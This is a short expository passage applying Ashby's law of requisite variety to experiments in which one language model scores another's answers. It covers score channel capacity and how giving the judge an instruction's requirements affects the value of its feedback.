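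*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests Ashby's requirements experimentally. Developers often have one language model score another's answers, and the second model uses the scores to improve. The judge is then a regulator, and Ashby's law limits it to the capacity of the channel through which it reports. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and the scores in the experiment carried only 1.56. Suppose an instruction has ten requirements, each of which an answer meets or fails. That gives 1,024 patterns of success and failure but only five scores, so at least one score must cover 205 or more patterns, and a score of 3 does not identify which requirements the answer missed.

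The experimenters varied how many of an instruction's requirements they gave the judge. Their measure of the feedback's effect was −0.120 when the judge was given none, +0.042 when it was given 63 percent and +0.048 when it was given all of them. Feedback from a judge without the requirements made things worse, and nearly all the gain came from providing the first 63 percent. They also tried more detailed reports, from a single score to free text to itemized lists. The most accurate reports gave the best results, but they did not always carry the most bits. This is consistent with Ashby's law, which sets only the minimum variety a regulator needs and does not guarantee that a judge with a wide channel will send correct feedback.
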